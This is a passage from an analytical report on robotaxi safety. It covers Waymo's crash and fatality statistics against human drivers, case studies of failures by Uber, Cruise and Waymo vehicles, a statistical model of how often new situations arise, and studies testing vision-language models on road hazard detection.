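Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes, 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes and 91% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead. The pedestrian and cyclist crashes are too few to support any conclusion.

The difference varied between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher (4% in the press release), but Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there and had two crashes. With one crash, its rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate. More than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, but this hardly affects the overall result. Waymo's crash rate is still 67% lower when each city's human rate is weighted by Waymo's mileage there.

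Teoh and colleagues made a subjective judgment about which crashes a reasonable person would report, and they relied on accounts written by the companies. But the gap would close only if they had wrongly dismissed about 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they judged too minor to report. Across all companies, the federal records mention police involvement in only 16% of the crashes the researchers dismissed.

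### Waymo's own figures

Waymo also publishes a comparison, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles in the same four areas and Atlanta. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, about 183 instead of 1,024. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, about three instead of 58, as well as 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. In September 2026, Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury. That number is the estimated reduction in injury crashes, assuming each would have hurt at least one person.

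An earlier peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo covered 56.7 million miles. It found reductions of 85% in suspected serious injuries, 92% in pedestrian crashes and 96% in crashes at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Teoh and colleagues took Waymo's mileage from this study, so the two analyses cover much of the same driving and are not independent samples. Their similar conclusions do show that the result doesn't depend on one way of counting.

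These rates don't account for who caused each crash. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in Understanding AI, reviews Waymo's reports on 78 driverless crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 24 more, another road user hit it from a different direction, and in two, no other road user touched it. Responsibility was mixed or unclear in the remaining four, including the collision with the child in Santa Monica. Waymo wrote these reports itself, but it would be hard to misreport which vehicle hit the other from behind in so many cases.

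### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese services

No comparable crash rate exists for any other company. Amazon's Zoox reports its crashes but not its driverless mileage. Tesla redacts its accounts of driverless-taxi crashes, and Understanding AI could say only that the company had reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March. Tesla publishes figures for its driver-assistance system, which it describes as about seven times safer than an average driver. But *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) explains that this record depends partly on the person supervising the system.

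The Chinese service Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had driven over 118 million driverless miles. The Chinese government doesn't publish crash data, and the Berkeley researcher Steven Shladover says government censors take down the public's posts about driverless cars crashing or having problems.

Researchers can still compare the kinds of crash that different companies have, because this doesn't require mileage. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify federal reports from all American operators. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones (0.19 to 0.56 times as large, depending on which crashes counted as reportable), as did crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path (0.23 to 0.46 times). Turning crashes were the kind that gave autistic drivers in New Jersey trouble, but their small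 share here suggests that judging oncoming traffic isn't a special weakness of driverless cars. However, either vehicle may have been the one turning.

In rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind. Excluding Waymo, the dominant operator, the figure was 14, but with an interval from 0 to 45. Other companies' cars may therefore also be hit from behind much more often than they hit the vehicle ahead. These figures don't measure how often cars crash, so other companies' cars may still crash more often than Waymo's.

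### What the comparison leaves out

Both analyses use the average human driver as the benchmark, including impaired and distracted drivers. Some of Waymo's simulations use a stricter benchmark, a sober driver who is watching the danger, but we can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers without knowing how many miles they drive, which nobody does. To match Waymo in the IIHS study, sober, attentive drivers would need to have less than a third as many crashes as the average driver and about a fifth as many injury crashes.

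Other benchmarks exist, though none is ideal. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with ride-hail drivers, but Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles in its pilot at the time. A later study used insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo reports that its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the average human-driven vehicle and 90% fewer than recent models, so newer safety features explain little of the gap.

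The choice of streets matters more. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. The institute's figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and denser areas generally have more crashes. Waymo also raises the human figure to allow for unreported crashes. But it counts every alleged injury in its own crashes, whereas Teoh and colleagues left out those they thought nobody would have reported. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco by the institute's method and 90% fewer by Waymo's, although the periods also differ.

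Waymo's overall 82% reduction in injury crashes includes an allowance for human crashes that go unreported. If 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, the true total is the reported number divided by 0.68. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%.

Slower roads may also skew the comparison. In *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Henry Liu, who runs a driverless-vehicle test centre at the University of Michigan, said it was unfair to compare driving mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less with human driving in general. Excluding freeways only partly corrects for this. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. At least a fifth of the human crashes were on roads with limits above 45 mph, where Waymo had none. City streets may produce more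 crashes per mile, but low-speed crashes do less harm, so slower roads could account for some of the reduction in serious injuries.

Driverless cars also often travel empty. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside. Jang found that 28% of the more serious driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of similar crashes of human-driven cars. Among driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about two-fifths of the difference. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments were also 82% rarer.

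Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out some crashes. In October 2025, a Waymo that wasn't supposed to use freeways drove onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in a lane. A driver trying to go around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The comparison excludes this crash because it happened on a freeway, and would have excluded it anyway because the Waymo didn't touch either vehicle. Police records of human crashes also leave out vehicles that appear uninvolved, so the no-contact rule makes for a fair comparison, but it omits a kind of harm that may be more common among cars that stop when their software can't determine how to proceed.

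Crash rates also don't count blocked ambulances, jams during a power cut, or a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. Extra traffic is another possible harm. If Waymo's injury-crash rate is 82% lower than the human rate, a Waymo can drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaces before injury crashes increase. But trips that people would otherwise have made by train, or not at all, don't replace any human driving.

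### Deaths

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a perfect record would take a long time to prove anything. Suppose human drivers cause *r* deaths per mile. If a driverless fleet had the same rate, the chance of no deaths in *M* miles would be

*e*^(−*rM*)

A fleet with a death rate of *r* per mile has about a 5% chance of driving 3/*r* miles without a death. A fleet with no deaths therefore needs about 3/*r* miles to show at 95% confidence that its rate is below *r*. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate since 2014 at about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that its rate is below 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death.

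Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles of the IIHS study, but human drivers would have been involved in only about 1.1 over that distance, so an equally safe fleet would have had a one in three chance of the same result. Zipper reports two fatal crashes by the time Waymo had driven about 127 million miles. AGI Friday's *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)* describes a crash in San Francisco in which a reckless driver hit a line of stationary cars that included a Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, according to Waymo's account, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing down for a pedestrian, fell into the road and died after another car hit him.

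A third death followed in Dallas in August 2026. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reported that, according to police, a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's published comparison does not cover Dallas or that date. In 2018, before any of this driving, an Uber test car with a safety driver on board struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at Berkeley, divided 127 million miles by two deaths and concluded that Waymo had a higher death rate than American drivers, who travel about 80 million miles per death. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because when two human-driven cars collide and someone dies, the national figure counts one death against the miles of both vehicles, whereas Raifman's method counts the whole death against the Waymo. A fairer comparison counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes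 for both Waymo and human drivers. The human rate in the IIHS data was 2.2 such vehicles per 100 million miles, or about 2.8 over 127 million miles, compared with two for Waymo.

At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. If Waymo was in only two, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a 6% chance of being in two or fewer. Waymo was in about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, unless police reports are missing. With three fatal crashes, the chance rises to about 15%. These results suggest that Waymo is safer, but they don't meet the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. The human rate also comes from earlier years and a slightly different set of cities.

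Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to draw a conclusion about fatal crashes alone. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, estimated that a clear comparison would take about two billion miles. The distance needed depends on how much safer the cars are. At the IIHS rate, a fleet with half as many fatal crashes per mile as human drivers would need roughly 500 million miles to show the difference, and one with a fifth fewer would need about three billion.

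All of this assumes that the software stays the same. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because a new version might be much more dangerous. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, one version would have to run unchanged for about 14 months to reach 240 million miles without a death.

Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. It reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. That is some reason to expect fewer deaths, but the simulations don't include crashes that only a driverless car would have.

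### How narrow the cars were

The IIHS data are the better test of a narrow system. All 50 million miles were driven before Waymo described, in 2025, a component trained with Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. More than four-fifths of the 271 million miles in Waymo's own comparison were driven in 2025 and 2026, when that component may have been running.

Even the earlier cars may not have been completely narrow. About 40 million of the 50 million miles came in 2024, and Waymo could have used a general-purpose model before describing one publicly. Engineers also commonly train a vision network on general photographs before training it on road images, which would include some data unrelated to driving. Waymo hasn't published a full account of what software its cars ran in each period or what data that software was trained on.

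Waymo's earlier and later records show similar reductions in crashes. Waymo reported 92% fewer pedestrian crashes over 56.7 million miles and 93% fewer pedestrian crashes with injuries over 271 million miles, and the reduction at intersections was 96% in both records. Its cars therefore already avoided most ordinary crashes before any later additions. The similarity is only weak evidence that those additions made little difference, because the later total includes the earlier miles and the earlier reductions left little room to improve.

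If the earlier cars were narrow or nearly so, their record is strong evidence against the claim that a car needs a general-purpose model on board to have fewer crashes than the average human driver on mapped city streets. Much of the improvement came in crashes that can be avoided by constant attention and a safe speed, such as running into the vehicle ahead or leaving the road. Avoiding many of these crashes doesn't require knowing why the car in front stopped.

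The record is a much weaker test of the stricter standard, which is handling every situation that a competent human handles. Waymo argues that its cars regularly meet many challenging situations, such as a pedestrian appearing from behind a parked car, and that its crash rate would be higher if they couldn't handle them. This is a good argument for common situations. But suppose that certain strange situations together occur once in ten million miles, and that the car injures someone every time. This would add 0.1 injury crashes per million miles. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars had 0.28 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers had 1.49, so such failures could account for more than a third of Waymo's injury crashes and its cars would still have 81% fewer than human drivers.

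Remote staff also make the crash record harder to interpret. They can do little about sudden collisions, but they can help with a confusing scene, which is where broad knowledge should matter most. When such a scene ends without a crash, the record doesn't show whether the car's software or a person worked out what to do.

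## Failures in unfamiliar situations

Driverless cars with a low crash rate may still fail in rare situations, so accounts of single incidents are better evidence than the crash rate of how the cars cope with strange situations. The useful questions about each incident are what the car detected, what its software failed to interpret or predict, what a competent driver would have known, and how the company fixed the problem.

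Two federal agencies publish most of the documents. The NTSB investigates crashes itself. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees recalls, but the companies write the recall reports, which therefore give their own explanations of what went wrong. A recall of a driverless car is usually a software update that doesn't require taking the car to a garage.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

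On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself at about 45 mph through Tempe, Arizona. A woman pushing a bicycle walked across the road ahead of it, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, when she was about 350 feet away. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched several times between labelling her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using its record of where she had been. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, so it kept predicting that she would stay out of the car's way.

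Even a correct label might not have been enough, because the software gave pedestrians a likely destination only near a crosswalk, and its design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Drivers know that people cross where they shouldn't, and Uber knew it too. The company's training for its safety drivers covered jaywalkers, and NTSB investigators found that its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The central reservation had a brick path that looked like a walkway, with signs telling people not to cross, and a person might have inferred from the signs that people did cross there.

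The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian and travelling at 43 mph. Stopping in time would have taken about 8.4 m/s² of braking, which was above Uber's limit of 7. Uber had programmed the software to wait a second before braking very hard, in case of a false alarm, and then to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Braking at 7 m/s² straight away would still have cut the impact speed to under 20 mph, if the brakes had reached full force at once.

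After the crash, Uber removed the one-second wait and made the software keep an object's history when its label changed. When the company replayed the sensor data through a newer version, the software recognised the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 metres. From that distance, the car could have stopped with ordinary braking of 2.3 m/s².

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking system to avoid interference between radars, although Volvo's simulations suggest that the system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

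### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The engineering firm Exponent investigated and found that the Cruise car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Carrier Management (2024) adds that the Cruise car could not have predicted the first collision. The car slowed slightly just before it hit her, ran over her with its left wheel and stopped.

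The software then lost track of her because most of her body was out of the lidar's view. It also misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact, which it responded to by pulling over. The car drove about another 20 feet at 7.7 mph, dragging her underneath.

A human driver who had just seen a woman fall in front of the car, felt a bump and lost sight of her would have known that she was probably underneath. Babies learn early that things still exist when they go out of view, an understanding psychologists call object permanence. The Cruise software had tracked her until the impact, but it did not use that information when it planned where the car would go next.

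Cruise paused its driverless service and recalled the software on 950 cars. It told NHTSA that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was.

### A flooded road in San Antonio, 2026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away and that nobody was hurt.

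Slowing down helps with most hazards, but it helps little in deep water, which can carry off a slow car as easily as a fast one. A car floats when it displaces its own weight in water. A 2.2-tonne electric SUV with an underside of about nine square metres floats when the water rises about 25 cm above its floor, or a little over 40 cm above the road. In shallower water, a current can still push the car sideways as the tyres lose their grip. A competent driver knows to turn round when moving water hides the road, even without doing this calculation.

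The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep all 3,791 affected cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This interim fix narrowed the cars' operational design domain but did not change what a car would do if it met a flood anyway. In May, Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy and told Transport Topics that it was working on further software safeguards.

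*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that described a passenger escaping through a window after another Waymo drove into floodwater.

### Stopped school buses, 2025 and 2026

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some Waymo driverless cars stopped or slowed for these buses and then drove on. According to NHTSA, one of the cars in Atlanta passed close to students who were getting off.

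Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, it released software with a new way of predicting what other road users intended. A car running this software and waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move off.

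The car had therefore detected the bus and responded correctly at first, but misjudged what would happen next. A human driver knows that a bus with its stop arm out is waiting for children, so a stopped car isn't delaying it. Even if the car were delaying someone, the children's safety would matter more.

Waymo changed the software to prioritise waiting for the bus, and every affected car had the update by 17 November. The company reported 12 citations for illegally passing school buses and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around stopped school buses.

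More incidents followed, and the Austin school district had documented 23 by late January 2026, according to Education Week (2026). At least one had a different cause, since a remote agent had wrongly told a stopped car that the bus had no active signals.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query", an investigation into whether the fix was adequate, after finding that most of the incidents it knew of happened after 17 November 2025. The problem had continued, but the update may still have made incidents less frequent. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in autumn 2025, so they covered roughly 18 million miles in the nine weeks when the faulty version was in wide use. They drove about 100 million in the first half of 2026. If 60% of the incidents came after the fix, the rate per mile would have fallen by about 70% or more. NHTSA hasn't published the data needed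 to check this, and miles are only a rough substitute for how often the cars encountered a stopped bus.

Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires somebody to record the offence.

### Closed freeway lanes, 2026

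In April 2026, Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones six times, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes to help its cars recognise closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

Waymo gave two causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. A human driver might also swerve between cones to avoid something in the road, but would know that people could be working on foot beyond the cones, and would slow down at once and look for a way out.

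Waymo suspended freeway service again and updated the software on all 3,871 affected cars by 29 June. The new version was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also got better at identifying planned closures in advance and made remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one.

### The power cut and the emergency crews

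Waymos also stopped in large numbers when much of San Francisco lost power in December 2025. The local news site SFist reported that the cars were seeking confirmation from remote staff about what to do at intersections. A competent driver treats a dark traffic light as an all-way stop. After two dark lights in a row, the driver also expects the next one to be dark, because a single power cut explains them all.

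Remote assistance works with a small staff because cars usually need help at different times. During a power cut, many need it at once. Waymo's roughly 70 agents could answer 420 requests a minute if each answer took ten seconds. In a hypothetical power cut, 1,000 cars might each reach a dark intersection every two minutes and request confirmation. That would produce 500 requests a minute, so a queue would form even if the agents did nothing else. Waymo would need far fewer agents if its software applied one answer to every dark traffic light in the area. It later announced an update to give all its cars information about power cuts, so that they could proceed more decisively.

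Less is public about what happened when Waymos blocked emergency crews. Maxwell reports that city leaders in Austin told CNN the cars had obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March 2026. A human driver might have seen people running and police cars arriving, and turned round before getting in anyone's way. A driver who did get in the way could have followed an officer's shouted instructions.

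The response came partly from governments. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported that Texas will require licences and emergency response plans. California now lets police cite the operators of driverless cars and lets authorities set up temporary no-go areas during an emergency. These areas are meant to keep the cars out of places that human drivers would often know to avoid without being told.

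### What best explains each failure

| Case | What the car detected | What it missed | What a competent driver would know | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | An object, with changing labels | A person was crossing | People cross away from crosswalks | Keep the object's history; brake without waiting |
| Cruise, San Francisco | The woman, then an impact | She was under the car | People out of sight are still there | Stay still after such a collision |
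| Flooded road | Possibly impassable water | Slowing down would not be enough | Floodwater can carry a car away | Keep cars away from likely floods |
| School buses | The bus, and at first the need to stop | The bus was staying put | Children may be crossing | Make waiting the priority |
| Freeway construction | Other hazards, but not always the construction | The lane or ramp was closed | People may be working there | Better recognition and new priorities |
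| Power cut | Intersections it was unsure about | One cause explained them all | Treat dark lights as stop signs | Give the cars information about power cuts |
| Emergency crews | Not public | Crews needed the space | Keep clear and follow instructions | State rules and no-go areas |

A failure that a person would have avoided through common sense can have a cause other than missing knowledge. The software may have had too few examples to learn from, a poor rule for deciding what to do, or an ordinary engineering fault. The fourth column is therefore not necessarily a list of what the cars needed to know. One way to distinguish these causes is to look for the smallest change that would have prevented the failure.

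In Tempe, that change was in the engineering. A program could have predicted the woman's path without knowing that she was a person, by remembering where she had been and assuming she would keep moving in the same way. There had been 50,000 trips along the route, so a lack of recordings is unlikely to explain the failure. The car did lack knowledge about jaywalkers, because its designers hadn't allowed for them, but the company had that knowledge and didn't put it into the software.

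A poor decision rule best explains the school-bus incidents that Waymo traced to its August release, because the cars had already stopped. A change in the prediction software exposed the fault, so this was also partly an engineering failure. NHTSA is still investigating the causes of the later incidents.

The flood case also looks more like a poor rule than a failure to recognise water. Waymo described the defect as slowing without stopping "on higher speed roadways", which suggests that the response depended on the type of road. Its engineers may have worried that another driver would hit a car that stopped in a fast lane. However, "potentially untraversable" could describe anything from a precise depth estimate to a vague warning about water. If the software didn't represent what deep water does to a car, missing world knowledge would partly explain the failure. Even then, a narrow system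 could follow a rule to stop before any water whose depth it couldn't measure.

Missing training data explains the construction zone failures better than it explains the other cases. Waymo's driverless cars had much less experience of freeways than of city streets, and some of them didn't recognise the closures. But the cars' wrong priorities were a separate problem, which more training images of traffic cones wouldn't necessarily have solved.

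The Cruise crash comes closer to a failure of basic understanding. The software had the facts it needed to infer where the woman was but didn't combine them. But its mistake about the direction of the impact was an engineering fault, and a rule to stay still after hitting anyone would have prevented the dragging. A program can also learn from traffic data alone to keep track of people it can't see. General knowledge would also have reduced the number of questions during the power cut, but a rule about dark traffic lights or a larger staff would have helped too.

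Of these failures, the blocking of emergency crews seems the most likely to result from missing world knowledge, because every emergency is laid out differently and the right response depends on what the crews are trying to do. It is also the failure with the least public evidence about what the software did.

None of the better-documented cases shows that preventing the failure required broad knowledge. Most of the situations weren't rare, since school buses, roadworks and jaywalkers are part of ordinary driving. The cars mishandled them because of particular design faults.

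Broad knowledge could still have helped as a backup. A person who had learned a bad rule about never delaying a bus would probably abandon it after seeing a child step off. The same general knowledge protects people from many mistakes, including ones nobody predicted, whereas engineers have to find each faulty rule in a narrow system. But this protection is unreliable. The remote agent who gave the wrong answer about the bus presumably knew about school buses, and the safety driver in Tempe knew that people jaywalk.

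### Human drivers and fleet-wide fixes

One defence of the cars is that people make the same mistakes. Human drivers regularly drive into floodwater, and some drown. In the Austin case with the remote agent, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB, and four of the five human drivers who passed the bus did so before the agent answered.

Data from one bus stop can't establish a rate, though. A fair comparison would divide each group's illegal passes by the number of times it met a stopped bus, on similar roads. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the recall report contains no figures. Without those rates, Waymo's belief that its cars do better than people around school buses is plausible but unproven. For floods, researchers would need to know how many human drivers and automated cars reached impassable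 water, and how many of each turned back.

Waymo also told CNN that the reported incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. This is a good reply to the claim that the cars are dangerous on average, but it's less relevant to how well they handle unfamiliar situations.

A second defence is that a company can correct a mistake across its whole fleet, whereas other drivers learn little when one person drives into a flood. Waymo applied the flood restrictions to 3,791 cars in a day and the school-bus update to 3,067 cars in 12 days.

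Software updates can also spread mistakes. The August 2025 update gave the school-bus fault to thousands of cars that had not shown it before. Shared software also makes cars more likely to fail together, as when seven cars entered closed lanes on one day. Human drivers make more varied mistakes, so they are less likely to block the same road for the same reason. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith told CNN that robotaxis were replacing one set of transport problems with another.

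### Whether the fixes converge

Fixing failures one at a time will make the cars safe in strange situations only if new kinds of failure become rarer. Some fixes do seem to last. In 2023, Cruise recalled software that could mispredict how articulated vehicles move. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*, Cruise determined that the same scenario would not recur after the update. But the changes Waymo made after the Phoenix incidents didn't stop its cars from entering construction zones in the Bay Area a month later. Similarly, the hardened Go programs resisted the attacks they had trained on but lost to variations.

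A simple model shows what convergence would require. Suppose a kind of situation turns up λ times per mile on average. The chance that the fleet hasn't met it after *M* miles is *e*^(−λ*M*). The rate at which the fleet meets new kinds of situation is therefore

new kinds per mile = sum of λ*e*^(−λ*M*) over all kinds

Nobody knows the values of λ, but they aren't needed. The expected number of kinds that the fleet has met exactly once is the sum of λ*M* × *e*^(−λ*M*), which is just *M* times the rate above. So we can estimate the rate from the fleet's own records:

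new kinds per mile ≈ kinds met exactly once / *M*

The Good–Turing estimate predicts how often new kinds of situation will appear from the number of kinds met exactly once. If a fleet has driven 100 million miles and met 60 kinds of difficult situation exactly once, a new kind should appear about every 1.7 million miles. If the number met exactly once is still 60 after 200 million miles, new kinds have become half as common. If it has risen to 120, they are as common as before, regardless of how many known kinds the engineers have fixed.

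The records have to include situations that the cars handled well. If they listed only failures, a kind of situation that was fixed after its first failure would appear only once, even if the cars met it again. The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind, since a closed ramp in Phoenix and a coned-off lane near San Francisco could be one kind or two. Ideally, two situations would count as the same kind if a fix for one also worked for the other.

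New cities are a bigger problem, because the estimate assumes that future miles resemble past ones. Waymo was expanding to 15 American cities by August 2026, and according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), its cars kept meeting situations they were not prepared for. A car that has learned to drive in Phoenix has had little practice with flash floods in San Antonio. Software changes can also bring back old failures, as the August update did with school buses, which the cars had apparently handled better before.

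The public evidence doesn't show whether Waymo's fixes are making failures rarer. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts the construction-zone recall as the company's sixth. At least two of the six came in the first half of 2026, when Waymo drove about 100 million of its 271 million miles. That is close to what a constant rate of recalls per mile would produce, but six recalls are too few to reveal a trend. The number of recalls also depends on what a company chooses to report and how closely regulators watch it.

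Comparing cities would provide better evidence. If fixes carry over to new cities, cars in the fifteenth city should have fewer new kinds of failure in their first million miles than cars in the fifth city did, and should need help from remote staff less often. Researchers would have to allow for differences in weather, roads and how cautiously each service was launched. They would also need to know how often each failure recurred after it was fixed.

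Developers could run a more direct test by keeping a copy of the software from just before a launch. After a year in the new city, they could replay every difficult situation from that year through the old copy in simulation and measure the share it handled. If that share rose from one launch to the next, the software would be getting better at handling situations its engineers hadn't yet seen. If it stayed flat, people would still have to find and fix unexpected problems in each new city.

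## General-purpose models in driving systems

Several developers are building vision-language models into cars to help them handle unfamiliar situations. These models have learned mostly from images and text unrelated to driving. Such a model can make a car safer only if it notices hazards and its output reaches the braking system in time.

### Do the models notice hazards?

*BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested three small, freely available models on 500 photographs of roads in Bangladesh, with rickshaws, roadside markets and buses that block the view. For each photograph, the model had to identify whether there was a hazard, what kind, how severe, and whether it was immediate or latent (not yet dangerous, but likely to become so).

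The models were right about whether there was a hazard 88% to 89% of the time, which a program that always answered "yes" would have matched, because 89% of the photographs contained one. They identified the right kind of hazard in 28% to 38% of the photographs, less than the 41% that a program would have scored by always answering "rickshaw". One of the models gave that answer for 426 of the 500 photographs.

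The models did worst on timing, with 2% to 12% of answers correct, although 81% of the photographs showed a latent hazard. This partly reflects how they used the labels. The lowest scorer, MiniCPM-V-4.6, answered "both", which was never correct, for 283 photographs and "immediate" for the rest. Treating a latent hazard as immediate would at least make a driver slow down. The errors about severity are harder to excuse. InternVL3 recognised none of the 58 most severe cases, and the other two models recognised 3 and 13.

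The models' recommendations usually overlapped with the right actions, but mostly because the models gave general advice such as slowing down. They rarely recommended more specific actions, such as watching the area hidden by a bus. Al Maruf and colleagues did not test people on the same photographs, so we can't tell how far the models fall short of a driver. A photograph also leaves out motion, which is often the best clue.

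Brusnicki, Piccinini and Betz (2026), in *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?*, tested more than 25 models on short sequences of frames from driving videos. They asked basic questions, such as whether the car was turning or accelerating and whether there was a traffic light, but did not ask about hazards. The best model, Qwen-VL-Max, answered 57% correctly, compared with a human baseline of 62.5%. Most models were good at detecting traffic lights. On acceleration, none scored above 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, while people scored 0.27 to 0.40.

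The overall gap between people and models depends on how the people saw the frames. Three of the eight human raters saw them laid out in a single image, as the models did, and scored 54% to 63%. The other five watched an animation and scored 62% to 65%. The best model scored 57%, within the range of the raters who had the same view. Brusnicki and colleagues also report a gap of 18.2%, which doesn't match the best model's score. The 62.5% baseline is about 10% higher than 57%, and the best rater's 65% is about 14% higher. Comparing the best rater with one of the models that scored 55% would give 18.2%.

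A model may also contain useful knowledge that such questions don't bring out. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang (2026) asked two larger models, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-4-26B, to mark where they would look for a given object in 4,887 everyday scenes. The correlations between their marks and people's eye movements were 0.73 and 0.70 when the object was in the picture, and 0.45 and 0.40 when it was absent.

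The second result is more relevant to driving, because a model can match people's search for a missing bottle only if it has learned where bottles tend to be. An experienced driver who checks the gap behind a parked van uses similar knowledge. But the order in which the models listed places to search hardly matched the order in which people looked, which matters because a driver may have time to check only one place.

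A model's hazard judgements can also change when the image is degraded but the scene stays the same. Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, blurred, darkened or partly covered 2,000 road images and tested CLIP, a 2021 model that measures how well an image matches a phrase. Richards compared each image's match to phrases such as "a cyclist in the lane" with its match to phrases such as "a clear lane ahead". The judgement changed in 14.4% of cases on average, and in 24.2% with motion blur. Most changes were from hazard to clear road, but covering part of the image mostly had the opposite effect. The study didn't measure whether the judgements were correct.

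In *Vision and Language*, Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026) used CLIP as an alarm on about 200 videos of unexpected hazards, such as a deer crossing the road. The version with the fewest false alarms caught 92% of the hazards but also went off in 30% of ordinary clips. If one clip in 1,000 contained a real hazard, only about one alarm in 330 would be real. CLIP did especially badly on emergency scenes, perhaps because it processes one frame at a time and can't detect that a light is flashing. Rewording the phrases for roadworks cut the score for that category by nearly half.

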